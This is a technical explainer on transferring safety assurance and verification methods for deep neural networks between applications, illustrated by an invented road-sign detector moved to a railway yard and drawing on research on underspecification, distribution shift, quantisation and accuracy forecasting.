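# Transferring assurance and method choices for deep neural networks between applications

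## What assurance of a deep network consists of and what can be transferred

A deep neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a camera image, into an output, such as the label "stop sign", by passing numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. Engineers choose the layout of the layers but do not write the rules that connect input to output. Instead, an automatic procedure adjusts the numerical weights inside the layers until the outputs match a large collection of examples.

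Assurance means justified confidence that a system meets a stated claim, for instance that it is acceptably safe, in a stated context. For a network in a car or a hospital, this confidence is expensive to obtain because it requires labelled images, test drives, clinical trials and independent review. A company that has paid for this work will want to reuse it when the network moves to a new application, meaning a different task, system or environment. Transfer is the use of evidence, a method, an argument or an acceptance threshold from one application to support a claim in another.

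### Training and testing

Most networks in safety-related products are trained by supervised learning. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard account. Developers assemble a training set of pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), where each x is an image and each y is its correct label. They assume that an unknown function f produced the labels, so that y = f(x), and they look for a function h that approximates f. A loss function measures how far the outputs of h are from the labels, and training changes the weights step by step to reduce the loss. A single high-definition video frame holds 1920 × 1080 × 3 values, about 6.2 million, so no training set can contain more than a tiny fraction of the possible images. The developers want generalisation, meaning correct outputs on images outside the training set.

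A network can fit its training examples very closely, noise included, and still do badly on new ones, so developers hold some of the data back. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019), a survey of assurance methods from data collection to deployment, distinguishes three sets of data. The development team trains the network on the first and uses the second, the validation set, to check progress and tune the training settings. An independent team can keep the third, the verification set, for the final test, and may deliberately add difficult cases to it. The error rate from that test describes how the network performs on inputs like those in the verification set and is at best a guess for other inputs.

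### Data in place of a specification

Testers check conventional software against a written specification of what it must do. Nobody can specify, pixel by pixel, what makes a stop sign. In *Safe AI*, Rueß and Burton (2022) describe the training examples as interpolation points. The data fix the intended output at those points, and the trained network fills in everything between them. The network may even get some of the points wrong.

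The data therefore serve as a specification, and a gap in the data is a gap in the requirements. Ashmore and colleagues say a data set should be relevant to the place of use (German road signs are unsuitable for a car in Britain), complete in its combinations of features, balanced between classes, and accurate in its measurements and labels. A data set can fail on any of these without anyone noticing. For example, if patients who already have a diagnosis carry distinctive identification numbers, a diagnostic network can learn to detect the numbers instead of the disease. It will then score well on test data with the same flaw and fail on new patients. Reviewing the requirements document would not reveal this fault, because the fault is in the data.

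The work runs in a cycle. Engineers start from requirements on the complete system (the car must obey stop signs) and derive from them requirements on the network. They collect and label data, train the network, and verify it by testing and sometimes by mathematical proof. They then deploy it by connecting it to sensors, processors and ordinary software. They monitor it in operation, eventually update it with new data, and begin again. If a result is poor at any stage, the team returns to an earlier one. In 2019 Ashmore and colleagues found few methods for the update step. Later work has begun to fill this gap. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, covers approaches in which monitoring in service triggers the gathering of new evidence and another safety evaluation when conditions change.

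### The safety case

In many industries, the results of this work go into a safety case. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (Kelly, 2003) defines a safety case as a clear, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a stated context. The argument explains why the evidence, such as test results, analyses and operating records, supports the safety claim. Kelly had reviewed safety cases that contained hundreds of pages of fault tables but barely explained what the tables proved. He insists on both evidence and argument, because an argument is unfounded without evidence to support it, and readers can't tell what unexplained evidence shows.

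Context and assumptions also matter a great deal for transfer. The context specifies the system, its version and the surroundings for which the claim holds. An assumption is something taken as given in the argument, such as that the camera works. Goal Structuring Notation, a widely used way of drawing safety cases, has a separate symbol for each element and another for justifications, which record why a step or method is adequate.

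"Acceptable" also has to be defined, since no system is absolutely safe. Engineers compare the remaining risk with a level that society or a regulator tolerates, and they grade the rigour of the work by the harm a failure could do. This grade is called an integrity level. In ISO 26262, the car industry's functional-safety standard, it depends on how severe the harm would be, how often people are exposed to the hazard, and how well someone could still control the situation. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) applies the same factors to a large language model and criticises the developer's published case for lacking such a grade. The reviewers also wanted the case to state what observed behaviour would invalidate it. This is a sensible requirement for any network, and it matters more when someone proposes to reuse the case elsewhere.

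### Why a claim holds only in its context

Kelly writes that "Context-free safety is impossible to argue" and invites the reader to try it with a house brick. The same brick that is harmless in a wall can kill someone if dropped from a scaffold. Ashmore and colleagues likewise say that an identical model can be fit for purpose in one system and unfit in another.

For automated vehicles the usual statement of context is the operational design domain (ODD), which BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) defines, following the engineering body SAE, as the operating conditions for which the designers made the system. It covers such things as weather, geography, time of day and road type. But a list of permitted conditions is not enough. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider an automated vehicle that drives in one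 city through winter and then through summer. The streets stay the same and so does the vehicle, yet rain, darkness and glare come up with different frequency. They therefore treat the domain as a probability distribution over scenarios. The frequencies make up the operating profile, and the overall failure rate depends on them:

overall failure rate = sum over all conditions of (share of the condition × failure rate in that condition)

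In a hypothetical example, a detector misses 1% of signs in clear air and 10% in fog. At a site where 5% of signs are seen in fog, it misses 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 10% = 1.45% of all signs. At a site where 40% are seen in fog, it misses 4.6%, more than three times as many, even though the network is the same and the ODD permits fog at both sites. *CUBICS* (2026) addresses this by dividing the ODD into situations, for instance by weather or lighting, with a separate failure estimate for each.

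Distribution shift is any difference between the data engineers used to build or test a network and the data it receives in use. Ashmore and colleagues trace it to several causes. The original data may have been too narrow, or the owner may have used the system more widely than its makers intended. A sensor may degrade, or an attacker may tamper with the input. The world also changes, sometimes because people adapt their behaviour to the model.

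### An invented example: from the road to the railway yard

Suppose a firm sells a road-sign detector for cars. The firm, its product and the railway yard below are invented, but the safety requirements come from a worked example by Paterson and colleagues. The detector must correctly find a stop sign in 95% of the video frames in which one stands within 80 metres on the vehicle's planned path. It must place the sign within 1.2 metres of its true position, and the proportion of frames in which it reports a nonexistent stop sign must be below 1%.

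These numbers depend on facts about driving. Paterson and colleagues begin with the number of stop signs that a careful and competent human driver might miss in 1,000 miles. They use the number of stop signs along those miles to convert this into a tolerable chance of missing any one sign, then use the camera's frame rate and the decision software's rule for combining successive frames to convert that chance into a share of frames. The distance of 80 metres reflects top speed and the worst expected braking. The limit on false detections exists because a car that brakes unnecessarily may be hit from behind. Paterson and colleagues name these factors and state the results but don't show the calculations in between, so the figures are best taken as illustrations.

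The firm now wants to mount its detector on a shunting locomotive, which moves wagons around a yard, to read the boards beside the track.

| What changes | On the road | In the yard |
|---|---|---|
| Camera height | 1.3 m, behind a windscreen | 3 m, in the cab |
| Weather and light | mostly clear, mostly daytime | frequent river fog, half the work at night under floodlights |
| Sign types | standard road signs | stop boards, speed boards and shunting limits, often low and dirty |
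| Speed and braking | 72 km/h, slowing at 3 m/s² | 25 km/h, slowing at 0.3 m/s² |
| Consequence of a miss | the car enters a junction, where other drivers may still avoid it | the locomotive, which cannot steer, runs towards wagons or track workers |
| Consequence of a false detection | a possible rear-end collision | mostly lost time |

The network's weights, the camera model, the processor, the output format (a box and a label) and the firm's testing tools stay the same. Fog also scatters light in the yard as it does on the road.

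The 80-metre requirement can mislead when it is carried over from the car to the locomotive. Stopping distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration. The car needs about 67 metres, which leaves 13 for processing and for the brakes to respond. The locomotive, at roughly a third of the speed, needs all 80 metres, which leaves nothing for either. But it takes almost three times as long to cover that distance, so the detector gets almost three times as many frames of each board. The requirement is therefore too lax about distance and, given the extra frames, perhaps stricter than necessary about detection. It is unclear how much the extra frames help, because a board covered in brake dust is covered in every frame.

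### Four things that can move separately

Engineers who say they can "reuse the assurance" of such a detector may mean any of four things: a measured result (evidence), the way of measuring it, the structure of the argument, or the threshold the result had to meet. Each can remain valid after the move to the yard when others do not.

As Ashmore and colleagues note, a network typically performs the same number of calculations whatever the picture shows. The processing time per frame measured on the road therefore holds in the yard, provided that the firm keeps the same processor and software. This evidence carries over even though the processing time must now meet a different deadline, and even if the old argument about junctions and following traffic no longer applies. The miss rate measured for road signs does not carry over, because the measurement included no shunting boards.

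A method can transfer even when its results do not. The firm might add artificial fog to its test images, a little more each time, and note the point at which detection falls below the limit. DeepTest, a tool for driving software that Ashmore and colleagues describe, uses the related principle that adding fog or lens distortion to an image should not change the right answer. The firm's procedure makes as much sense for yard boards as for road signs, but none of the numbers it produced on the road still apply. Other methods do not transfer at all. Testers of conventional software record how many branches of the code their tests have exercised. Even full branch coverage is almost no evidence about a trained network, because the same few lines of code run whatever the weights are. There are coverage measures designed for networks, but Ashmore and colleagues doubted that one threshold could suit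 every application.

The structure of an assurance argument can be reused even when all of its evidence has to be replaced. In either setting, a safety engineer could argue that the requirements address the hazards, the data reflect the requirements, the tests cover the conditions that matter, and deployment preserves what the tests established, with entirely new evidence for each claim. AMLAS, the methodology of Paterson and colleagues, provides templates for such arguments, and engineers have used it in healthcare, automotive and aerospace projects. But the structure can also fail to transfer when the measurements remain valid. If the road argument relies on a driver who takes over when the detector has low confidence, it fails in an unmanned cab, even if the processor timings still apply.

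A threshold is easier to transfer the higher it stands in the chain of derivation. Both the road and the yard could adopt the standard "no worse than the person who does the job today", and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues find related standards in transport safety, medical-device regulation and general functional safety. The threshold of 95% of frames is harder to transfer, because each step in deriving it from tolerable harm relied on another fact about roads. Even the top-level standard does not transfer automatically, because what counts as sufficiently safe depends on the societal context, as Rueß and Burton stress. A regulator may well judge risks to trained railway staff differently from risks to the public.

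### Software reuse as a partial model

Engineers have reused conventional software for decades, and this practice offers a model for transferring assurance. For example, a routine that calculates braking distance comes with a specification of permitted speeds, permitted decelerations and maximum error. An engineer who checks that a locomotive falls within those ranges can then rely on the old tests. Ashmore and colleagues think that engineers who reuse a trained model may likewise be able to reuse its assurance evidence, as long as the assumptions behind that evidence also hold in the new domain.

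For a network this condition is very hard to check. The braking routine can reject a negative speed, but the detector accepts an image from the yard because it has the right number of pixels in the right format. It then returns a label, quite possibly a wrong one with high confidence. Ashmore and colleagues separate the input domain, which is everything the software can accept, from the operational domain, the far smaller set of inputs expected in actual use. Conventional interface checks keep out inputs that fall outside the input domain. The evidence about a network applies to the operational domain, whose boundary nobody can specify in pixels. According to Rueß and Burton, traditional safety engineering also assumed that behaviour is deterministic, the operating context is well defined and a complete specification exists before operation starts. Four years earlier, *Safely Entering the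 Deep* (2018) had already called deep networks a major paradigm shift for anyone working to ISO 26262.

Developers usually change a network before reusing it. In transfer learning, they keep the layers that detect general features such as edges and shapes, and train the remaining layers on new examples. The firm could teach its detector the yard boards this way with far fewer images than it needed for the road. But this produces a different network, which may have inherited faults from the old one, and the old test results do not apply to it. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues count both the system and its surroundings as context, and here both have changed.

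The model fits best where the component is ordinary software, such as the code that resizes images or passes a warning to the brakes. But such software is not always cleanly separate from the network. In an example from Paterson and colleagues, the vehicle's processor requires a lighter software library, which stores the weights with less precision. They repeat the verification on the new hardware, even though the network has not been retrained, because the detector may now perform worse.

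Engineers lack a principled rule for deciding how much assurance work to repeat. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes linking every safety claim to the assumptions under which its evidence remains valid. A new component that keeps the agreed interface might then need only a local check, whereas a change in how the system represents its surroundings could invalidate several claims at once. The rules for telling such cases apart have yet to be worked out. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues report that, in current practice, operating records are often either accepted in full or discarded. For the yard, that would mean accepting the detector's road record, which contains no shunting boards, or discarding it entirely.

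## What can be predicted about a network at each stage of its life

Research on trained networks shows that some of their behaviour carries over with surprising regularity, while some changes when a developer just repeats the training. These findings don't justify accepting the detector's road record in full as evidence about the yard, or discarding it.

### Three kinds of predictability

A network has average predictability if engineers can foresee its error rate on new data of the kind they tested it on. It has single-input predictability if they can tell whether it will get a particular image right. It has predictability under change if they can foresee how changes to the inputs, hardware or weights will affect its errors.

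Sometimes only a network's average performance can be predicted. Suppose the road-sign detector misses 50 signs in a test of 1,000. It will very probably miss between 36 and 64 of another 1,000 independent signs from the same roads. But if the missed signs look like the detected ones in every respect the firm can record, the best forecast for any single sign is a 95% chance of detection, and the firm has no basis for deciding when the vehicle should slow down. Suppose the firm then repeats the training from a different random start and gets a second detector that also misses 50. If both detectors were mounted behind the windscreen of the locomotive, one might miss 60 signs in 1,000 and the other 300, and the firm could not have predicted this difference from the road test.

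A system that makes more errors on average can be safer if its errors are more predictable. In *PredictaBoard*, Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) compare two imaginary driving systems. One always detects pedestrians by day but often misses them at night. The other makes fewer errors overall, but at random. They consider the first safer because its operator can arrange for a human to take over after dark.

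### Training: equal scores from different networks

A number called the seed fixes the arbitrary choices in training, such as the network's random starting weights. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, asked whether networks that differ only in their seed are interchangeable. They call a training process underspecified if it can return many networks that do equally well on held-out data. Similarly, a system of equations with more unknowns than equations can have many solutions, with no basis in the equations for preferring one.

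Under underspecification, networks trained with the same recipe go wrong in different ways. A fault in the data, such as identification numbers that give away a patient's diagnosis, would probably lead all networks trained on that data to make the same mistake, because making it improves their accuracy on that data.

D'Amour and colleagues looked for this by training 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that differed only in their random seed. They used the 1.3 million labelled photographs in the ImageNet collection. They also made 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on a far bigger collection, and varied only the random choices in its last stage of training. They tested every copy on ordinary ImageNet images, on the same images with severe artificial corruption, and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings. The spread in the table is the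 standard deviation between copies, in percentage points.

| Test images | ResNet-50: mean accuracy | ResNet-50: spread | BiT: mean accuracy | BiT: spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 | 86.2% | 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 | 55.5% | 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 | 46.2% | 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 | 51.5% | 0.8 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 | 72.3% | 0.2 |
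| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 | 52.0% | 0.5 |

The ResNet-50 copies' scores varied about 24 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, and a copy's score on ordinary images barely predicted its score on corrupted ones. When only the brightness was altered, the scores stayed close together. The seed therefore matters a great deal for some changes and hardly at all for others, and we can't tell which from the ordinary test. The same experiment shows that a network's average accuracy can be predictable even when its label for a single image is not. Two copies of ResNet-50 typically gave different labels to 16% of the ordinary images, including some that both got wrong, although their accuracies agreed to within a fraction of a point. On ObjectNet they disagreed about half the time.

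The medical evidence in the same paper is weaker. Ten copies of a network for diabetic eye disease differed more on a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test, and the smaller number of images is unlikely to explain this (p = 0.007). Two of the copies had nearly identical calibration (how closely predicted probabilities match actual frequencies) on all four familiar cameras but visibly different calibration on the fifth. For a classifier of skin conditions, the copies differed by more than chance would plausibly explain on only one skin type (p = 0.03), and D'Amour and colleagues treat that result as exploratory.

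Language models show a similar effect, which depends on their size. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the probabilities that models trained with different seeds assign to the next word. During training, these probabilities first grew sharply more alike and then diverged. They slowly converged again in the larger models but not in the smaller ones. Even then, the models agreed less reliably on rare words than on frequent ones. If vision networks behave the same way, copies will differ most in the rare situations for which testers have the fewest examples, but a study of text alone is not enough to conclude this.

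A mathematical argument in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis, 2026) limits what better scoring of the ordinary test could achieve. It uses two models and an input feature that is always zero in the test data. One model gives the feature no weight, and the other gives it a large weight. The two models give identical outputs on every test input, so they have the same accuracy, the same calibration and the same value for any other score computed from those outputs. The second model fails when it is moved to a place where the feature is sometimes present. In the yard, the feature might be a pattern of glare that only floodlights produce.

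The theorem proves that such pairs exist, but not that they are common, as Shakhovska and colleagues acknowledge. Its practical use is to show engineers which evidence can expose the faulty model. They can test it on inputs from the new setting, or examine its weights and its sensitivity to each input, but further analysis of the old outputs will never reveal the fault. A buyer who can only send inputs to a supplier's model and read the answers has fewer options, because they cannot examine its weights.

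A stress-test result therefore applies only to the weights that were tested, not to every network trained by the same procedure. If the sign-detector firm trains a new copy for each customer, it can expect each copy to score about the same on the ordinary test, but it has to repeat the fog tests on each one.

### Deployment: smaller numbers, different answers

Developers often shrink a network before they install it. In quantisation, they store each weight with fewer digits so that the network fits on a cheaper or faster processor. A trained weight is typically a 32-bit number, while an 8-bit weight can take only 256 values. If these values are evenly spaced from −1 to 1, they are about 0.0078 apart, so rounding moves a weight by at most about 0.0039.

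Each shift is tiny, but a network adds up thousands of weighted values in every layer, and the rounding errors add up with them. Suppose the detector scores an image 2.10 for "stop board" and 2.07 for "speed board". If rounding lowers the first score and raises the second by 0.02 each, the label changes. The same errors would not change the label of an image with scores of 6.0 and 1.0.

The average may barely change, because answers change in both directions. If quantisation turns 12 detections into misses and 11 misses into detections, the detector misses 51 signs in 1,000 instead of 50. The firm would report a change of 0.1 percentage points, although 23 answers are different. The answers that change are mostly those with a narrow margin between the top scores. Fog, dirt and darkness probably narrow the margins, so a comparison on clear road images would probably understate the effect in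 the yard.

Engineers can measure part of this without labelling any images, by running the full and quantised versions on the same images from the yard and counting the disagreements. The count shows how many answers changed, but they need labels to find out which version was right. The count may also miss a change in what the network relies on. In experiments by Shakhovska and colleagues, drift in the inputs undermined the guarantees on predictions, while compressing the model undermined the guarantees on explanations of which inputs drove a decision. A compressed network could therefore keep its score for reasons that no longer hold elsewhere. This is another reason to repeat the verification on the final hardware, as in the example from Paterson and colleagues.

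### Operation: drift and the straight line

Once the network is in service, its surroundings start to change. New floodlights change how a shunting board looks in an image, but not what it means. If the railway gives an existing board a new meaning, the correct answer changes even though the image does not. Engineers call both of these drift, but robustness to lighting does not help when a board's meaning changes.

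Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, took 162 models trained on satellite images from 2002 to 2013 and tested them on images from 2016 to 2018. They scored each model on the region of the world where it did worst. The later scores fell almost exactly on a straight line when plotted against the earlier ones (R² = 0.984, where 1 would mean that every point lies on the line). The scoring mixes the passage of time with differences between regions, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of age.

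The satellite result is one of several. Miller and colleagues tested more than 3,000 models across various pairs of data sets. For each pair they trained many models on the one kind of data, measured the accuracy of each on both kinds, and plotted one accuracy against the other. Older theory only limited how far apart the two accuracies could lie, according to how much the data differed, and within those limits anything could happen. The measurements were much more regular:

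Φ⁻¹(accuracy on new data) = a × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on old data) + b

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve. It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where accuracies would otherwise bunch together. The values of a and b depend on the change of data. With invented values of a = 1 and b = −0.4, a model with 90% accuracy on the old data has 81% on the new, and one with 95% has 89%.

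The fit was 0.996 for a re-creation of the ImageNet test set and similar for several re-creations of CIFAR-10, a smaller image collection. Changing the size of the model, the length of training or the amount of data moved a model along the line. The relation was looser for wildlife photographs from camera traps in new locations, with a fit of 0.881 for models first trained on ImageNet and 0.536 for those trained from scratch.

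Drawing the line requires labelled images from the new setting and several networks to test on them. A firm that had tried a few detectors in the yard could use it to forecast how an improved one would do there, but it could not have forecast how the first would do. The line also doesn't help in choosing between candidates with the same road score. Miller and colleagues and D'Amour and colleagues can therefore both be right. When networks vary widely in accuracy, the more accurate ones also do better on new data, but among 50 copies within a fraction of a point of each other, the differences on corrupted images are scatter around the line that the ordinary score cannot explain.

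Miller and colleagues found exceptions themselves. The most serious for medicine is Camelyon17, where the network decides whether a patch of tissue contains tumour. Hospitals stain and scan their samples differently. Among models with 95% accuracy on the hospitals that supplied their training images, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. The variation remained high after averaging over ten training runs of each model. Making strong artificial changes to the training images reduced the variation but did not eliminate it.

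Later researchers have questioned how far the line reflects real conditions of use. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that the relation can reverse, so that models with higher accuracy on the old data do worse on the new. Wrong labels in the training data, together with features irrelevant to the answer, can be enough to cause this. A model that fits the wrong labels has to use something to tell those examples apart, and it can use the irrelevant features. This lowers its accuracy when those features change in the new setting.

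Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many popular test sets lack the kind of change that would expose a harmful shortcut, so the straight line results from the choice of data. A locomotive yard may well contain such a change, in which case the published lines would falsely reassure the firm.

Averages can conceal the same problem within a single test set. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched shifted test sets for groups of examples on which the relation reverses. They found them in widely used benchmarks, sometimes making up more than half of the test set. A search for reversals is likely to find some, so the strength of the result depends on how large the groups were and on the recognisable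 features their members shared. According to the MIT EECS article *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, some of the best chest X-ray models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at a second, even though their average there was still high.

### Forecasting accuracy without labels

Labels from a new site are expensive, so researchers have tried to forecast accuracy there from unlabelled inputs alone. Some methods use the network's confidence. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) uses how often pairs of networks make the same prediction. When the accuracy of networks in the new setting is linearly related to their accuracy in the original one, so is the rate of agreement between pairs, with about the same slope. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so engineers can fit the agreement line and use it to estimate accuracy in the new setting.

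Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, compared ten such methods on 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted data sets. For each data set, they ranked the models by each method's forecast and by actual accuracy, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. This rank correlation is 1 when the rankings match, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. They counted a method as effective if its correlation was above 0.7.

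| Data set and type of change | Effective methods, out of 10 | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C: artificial corruption | 9 | 0.75 |
| NICO++: different backgrounds | 9 | 0.71 |
| FMoW: satellite images from later years and other regions | 4 | 0.44 |
| iWildCam: wildlife cameras in new places | 0 | 0.33 |
| Camelyon17: tissue from a new hospital | 2 | 0.19 |
| CelebA: blond men, after training mostly on blond women | 0 | 0.04 |
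| CheXpert: chest X-rays of women who are ill | 1 | −0.25 |

Earlier studies had mostly used artificial corruption, which turns out to be the easiest case. The agreement method scored 0.99 on artificial corruption but −0.64 on Camelyon17, where the linear relation behind the method also breaks down. Yu and colleagues suspect that changes of background are manageable because they alter the images but mostly not the relation between image and label. They blame the worst failures on overconfidence. A network that has learned to associate blond hair with women misclassifies blond men with high confidence, so a forecast based on confidence predicts high accuracy. The failures disappeared when they split another data set by category, which involved no such association.

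Even a successful forecast is of limited use in a safety case. With a high rank correlation, the firm can pick the best of several detectors for the yard, but it still won't know how many boards that detector will miss. The same limit applies to a result on drift over time by Shakhovska and colleagues. Their monitor used unlabelled inputs to predict errors up to six years ahead in texts about climate, with a rank correlation of 0.90. This looks promising as an early warning, but the result comes from one kind of text, and knowing that errors are rising is not enough to work out how large they are.

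### Retraining: why a small change can spread

Operators usually respond to drift by adding recent examples and retraining the network. In conventional software, programmers can often confine a correction to one branch of the code, but a network has no such branches because the same weights affect its outputs for many inputs.

A model with two weights is enough to show the effect. Suppose it scores each image from 0 to 1 on redness and on shape, and reports a stop board when the two scores add up to at least 0.6.

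| Image | Redness | Shape | Old score: 0.5 × redness + 0.5 × shape | New score: 0.2 × redness + 0.8 × shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean board | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00, found | 1.00, found |
| Dirty board | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.55, missed | 0.82, found |
| Board half hidden by a wagon | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.65, found | 0.44, missed |

The firm adds dirty boards to the training data, and training shifts weight from redness to shape. The model now detects the dirty boards but no longer detects the half-hidden ones, which the firm neither added nor removed. Anyone can work out which images are at risk in this model, but nobody can list them for a network with millions of weights. Results will still improve on a test set with few half-hidden boards.

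Chance is a second source of change. A developer who trains again from scratch usually uses a new seed, and the 16% disagreement between copies of ResNet-50 arose with no change in the data. Starting from the old weights avoids part of this, but the order of the examples and any newly added weights are still random. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports a recent example of this kind of retraining, in which developers adapted a language model with 35 billion weights to reason in Greek and repeated one adaptation with three seeds. Accuracy varied by 7.7 percentage points between seeds, more than it had with any change they had tried to the data or training recipe. They conclude that differences in accuracy between single runs at this scale are noise.

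Other properties of the same model held steady in all three runs. It reasoned entirely in Greek each time, and the reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words long. The developers regard the length as the better evidence of stability, because the figure for Greek was at its maximum and had little room to vary. Although three runs are few, a firm that wants to credit an improvement to its new data should train several copies with the old data and several with the new, and compare the two groups. How much of the safety case it must then redo depends on the claims in the argument.

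### Forecasting success on a single input

All the forecasts so far concern averages or rankings, but a driver or a doctor would often rather know whether the network can handle the case at hand. Pacchiardi and colleagues built PredictaBoard to measure how well this can be predicted for large language models. They pair each language model with an assessor, a second and usually much smaller model that sees only the question. The assessor learns from the language model's earlier successes and failures to estimate the probability that the language model will answer correctly. An operator can then reject a question or pass it to a person before the language model runs.

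In this setup, an assessor may not use the language model's answer, but it may use the model's internal activity while the model reads the question. One reason is that it is wasteful to generate an answer that is likely to be wrong. Another is that language models can produce persuasive wrong answers, which might mislead an assessor as they mislead people.

PredictaBoard scores the assessor in several ways. The Brier score is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

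Brier score = (1/n) × sum over all questions of (forecast − outcome)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the assessor's forecast and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A perfect assessor therefore scores 0. If a language model is right 75% of the time, an assessor that always forecasts 75% scores 0.1875. That forecast matches the model's average accuracy but doesn't help anyone choose between questions. Winkler's score rescales the Brier score so that this assessor gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1. AUROC is the chance that the assessor rates a question the model gets right above one it gets wrong. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

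A good assessor is not enough, because a language model that always fails is perfectly predictable. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore also score the language model and assessor as a pair. They reject the questions with the lowest forecasts, a few more at a time, and plot accuracy on the rest as an accuracy-rejection curve. The curve gives the predictably valid region, which is the largest share of questions the pair can accept while keeping the error rate within a chosen limit. For example, if a pair can accept at most 40 of 100 questions at a 5% error limit, getting 38 right, its predictably valid region is 40%.

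The experiments covered 41 language models, including three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, with 12 simple assessors for each, or 492 pairs in total. The assessors were trained on part of MMLU-Pro, a large set of exam-style questions, and tested on unseen questions from the same set. Most did slightly better or worse than the baselines. A few reached an AUROC near 0.7 and a Winkler's score near 0.15. The best pairs could still accept many questions when errors of up to 20% were allowed, which is unsurprising because the strongest language model was right 75% of the time without any filter. The accepted share fell drastically at a limit of 10% and was close to zero for limits stricter than 5%. The best pair often changed with the limit.

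Pacchiardi and colleagues then applied the assessors, without retraining them, to BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The accepted shares were lower again, and different pairs ranked highest. An assessor is a trained model, so its forecasts need evidence from the new application as much as the language model's answers do.

These results leave room for improvement. The language models date from 2024 or earlier, and the assessors used only numerical summaries of the question's wording. Assessors that use the language model's internal activity might do better, and the same paper cites earlier work with better forecasts on more than a hundred tasks. Human forecasters are not an obvious alternative, since they barely beat guessing in another cited test, where they predicted whether GPT-4 would answer a question correctly.

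### What each method takes for granted

Every assurance method relies on some of this predictability, often as an unstated assumption. With a proof, for example, no one has to predict how the network will behave on the inputs the proof covers, but someone still has to predict which inputs will arrive. For each family of methods, the table lists what must be predictable before its result can carry over, and something in the railway yard that would defeat it.

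| Method | What its result describes | What must be predictable for it to carry over | What could defeat it in the yard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out testing | the error rate of one set of weights on one mix of inputs | average performance, either on the same mix or separately for each condition in the new mix | boards and fog that the test set lacked |
| Operating records | failures per mile or per hour under one operating profile | average performance under the new profile, with the effect of any change to the weights | half the work takes place at night, and the record holds few night miles |
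| Formal verification | a property that holds for every input in a defined region | which inputs will arrive, and whether the weights and arithmetic match those in the proof | images outside the region, or quantised weights |
| Coverage measures | which parts of the network, or which combinations of conditions, the tests exercised | success or failure on untested inputs that exercise the same parts or conditions | a fogged board exercises the same parts as a clear sign, and the detector still misses it |
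| Runtime monitors | which inputs in operation call for an alarm | success or failure on single inputs, including those from the new setting | wrong labels with high confidence |
| Argument patterns | which claims need evidence and how they fit together | which claims a change of inputs, hardware or weights will affect | a step that relies on a driver in an unmanned cab |

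## Applying test results to a different input distribution

The statistical argument for applying a held-out error rate to other inputs holds only if those inputs come from the same distribution as the test examples. When they come from a different distribution, engineers can sometimes correct the error rate, but every correction requires some knowledge of the new setting.

### What a test set proves

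The road-sign detector that missed 50 signs in a test of 1,000 has a measured miss rate of 5%, but a detector with a true rate of 4% or 6% could easily have produced the same count. The Clopper-Pearson interval gives the range of true rates that fit the count, which for this test is 3.7% to 6.5% with 95% confidence. A detector with a true rate at the upper end of that range would have only a 2.5% chance of missing 50 signs or fewer, and one at the lower end would have only a 2.5% chance of missing 50 or more.

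Hoeffding's inequality is cruder but easier to use when planning a test:

chance that the true and measured rates differ by more than ε ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

Here n is the number of independent test examples and ε is the margin. Engineers who accept a chance of error δ need n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) examples. For 1,000 signs and δ = 5%, the margin is 4.3 percentage points, so the true miss rate could be from 0.7% to 9.3%. This range is wider than the Clopper-Pearson interval because the inequality must hold for every error rate, including 50%, where chance variation is greatest.

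Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, uses this formula for a network that detects no-entry signs while an aircraft taxis. The safety assessment allows the system to miss a sign in at most 2 of 10,000 taxi operations. The system examines 12 successive images and confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least 6. Pai calculates that the network may miss the sign in up to 12.4% of images, and sets the requirement at 10%. With half the difference between these rates as the margin (ε = 0.012) and δ = 0.001, the formula gives a required sample of 26,393 independent images.

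Successive video frames are not independent, since they show the same sign in the same light. A firm that collected 26,393 frames from a few dozen taxi runs would have far less evidence than it would from 26,393 independent images. The 12.4% limit has the same weakness. Pai treats the 12 images as independent trials, but fog that hides a sign in one image will probably hide it in the next.

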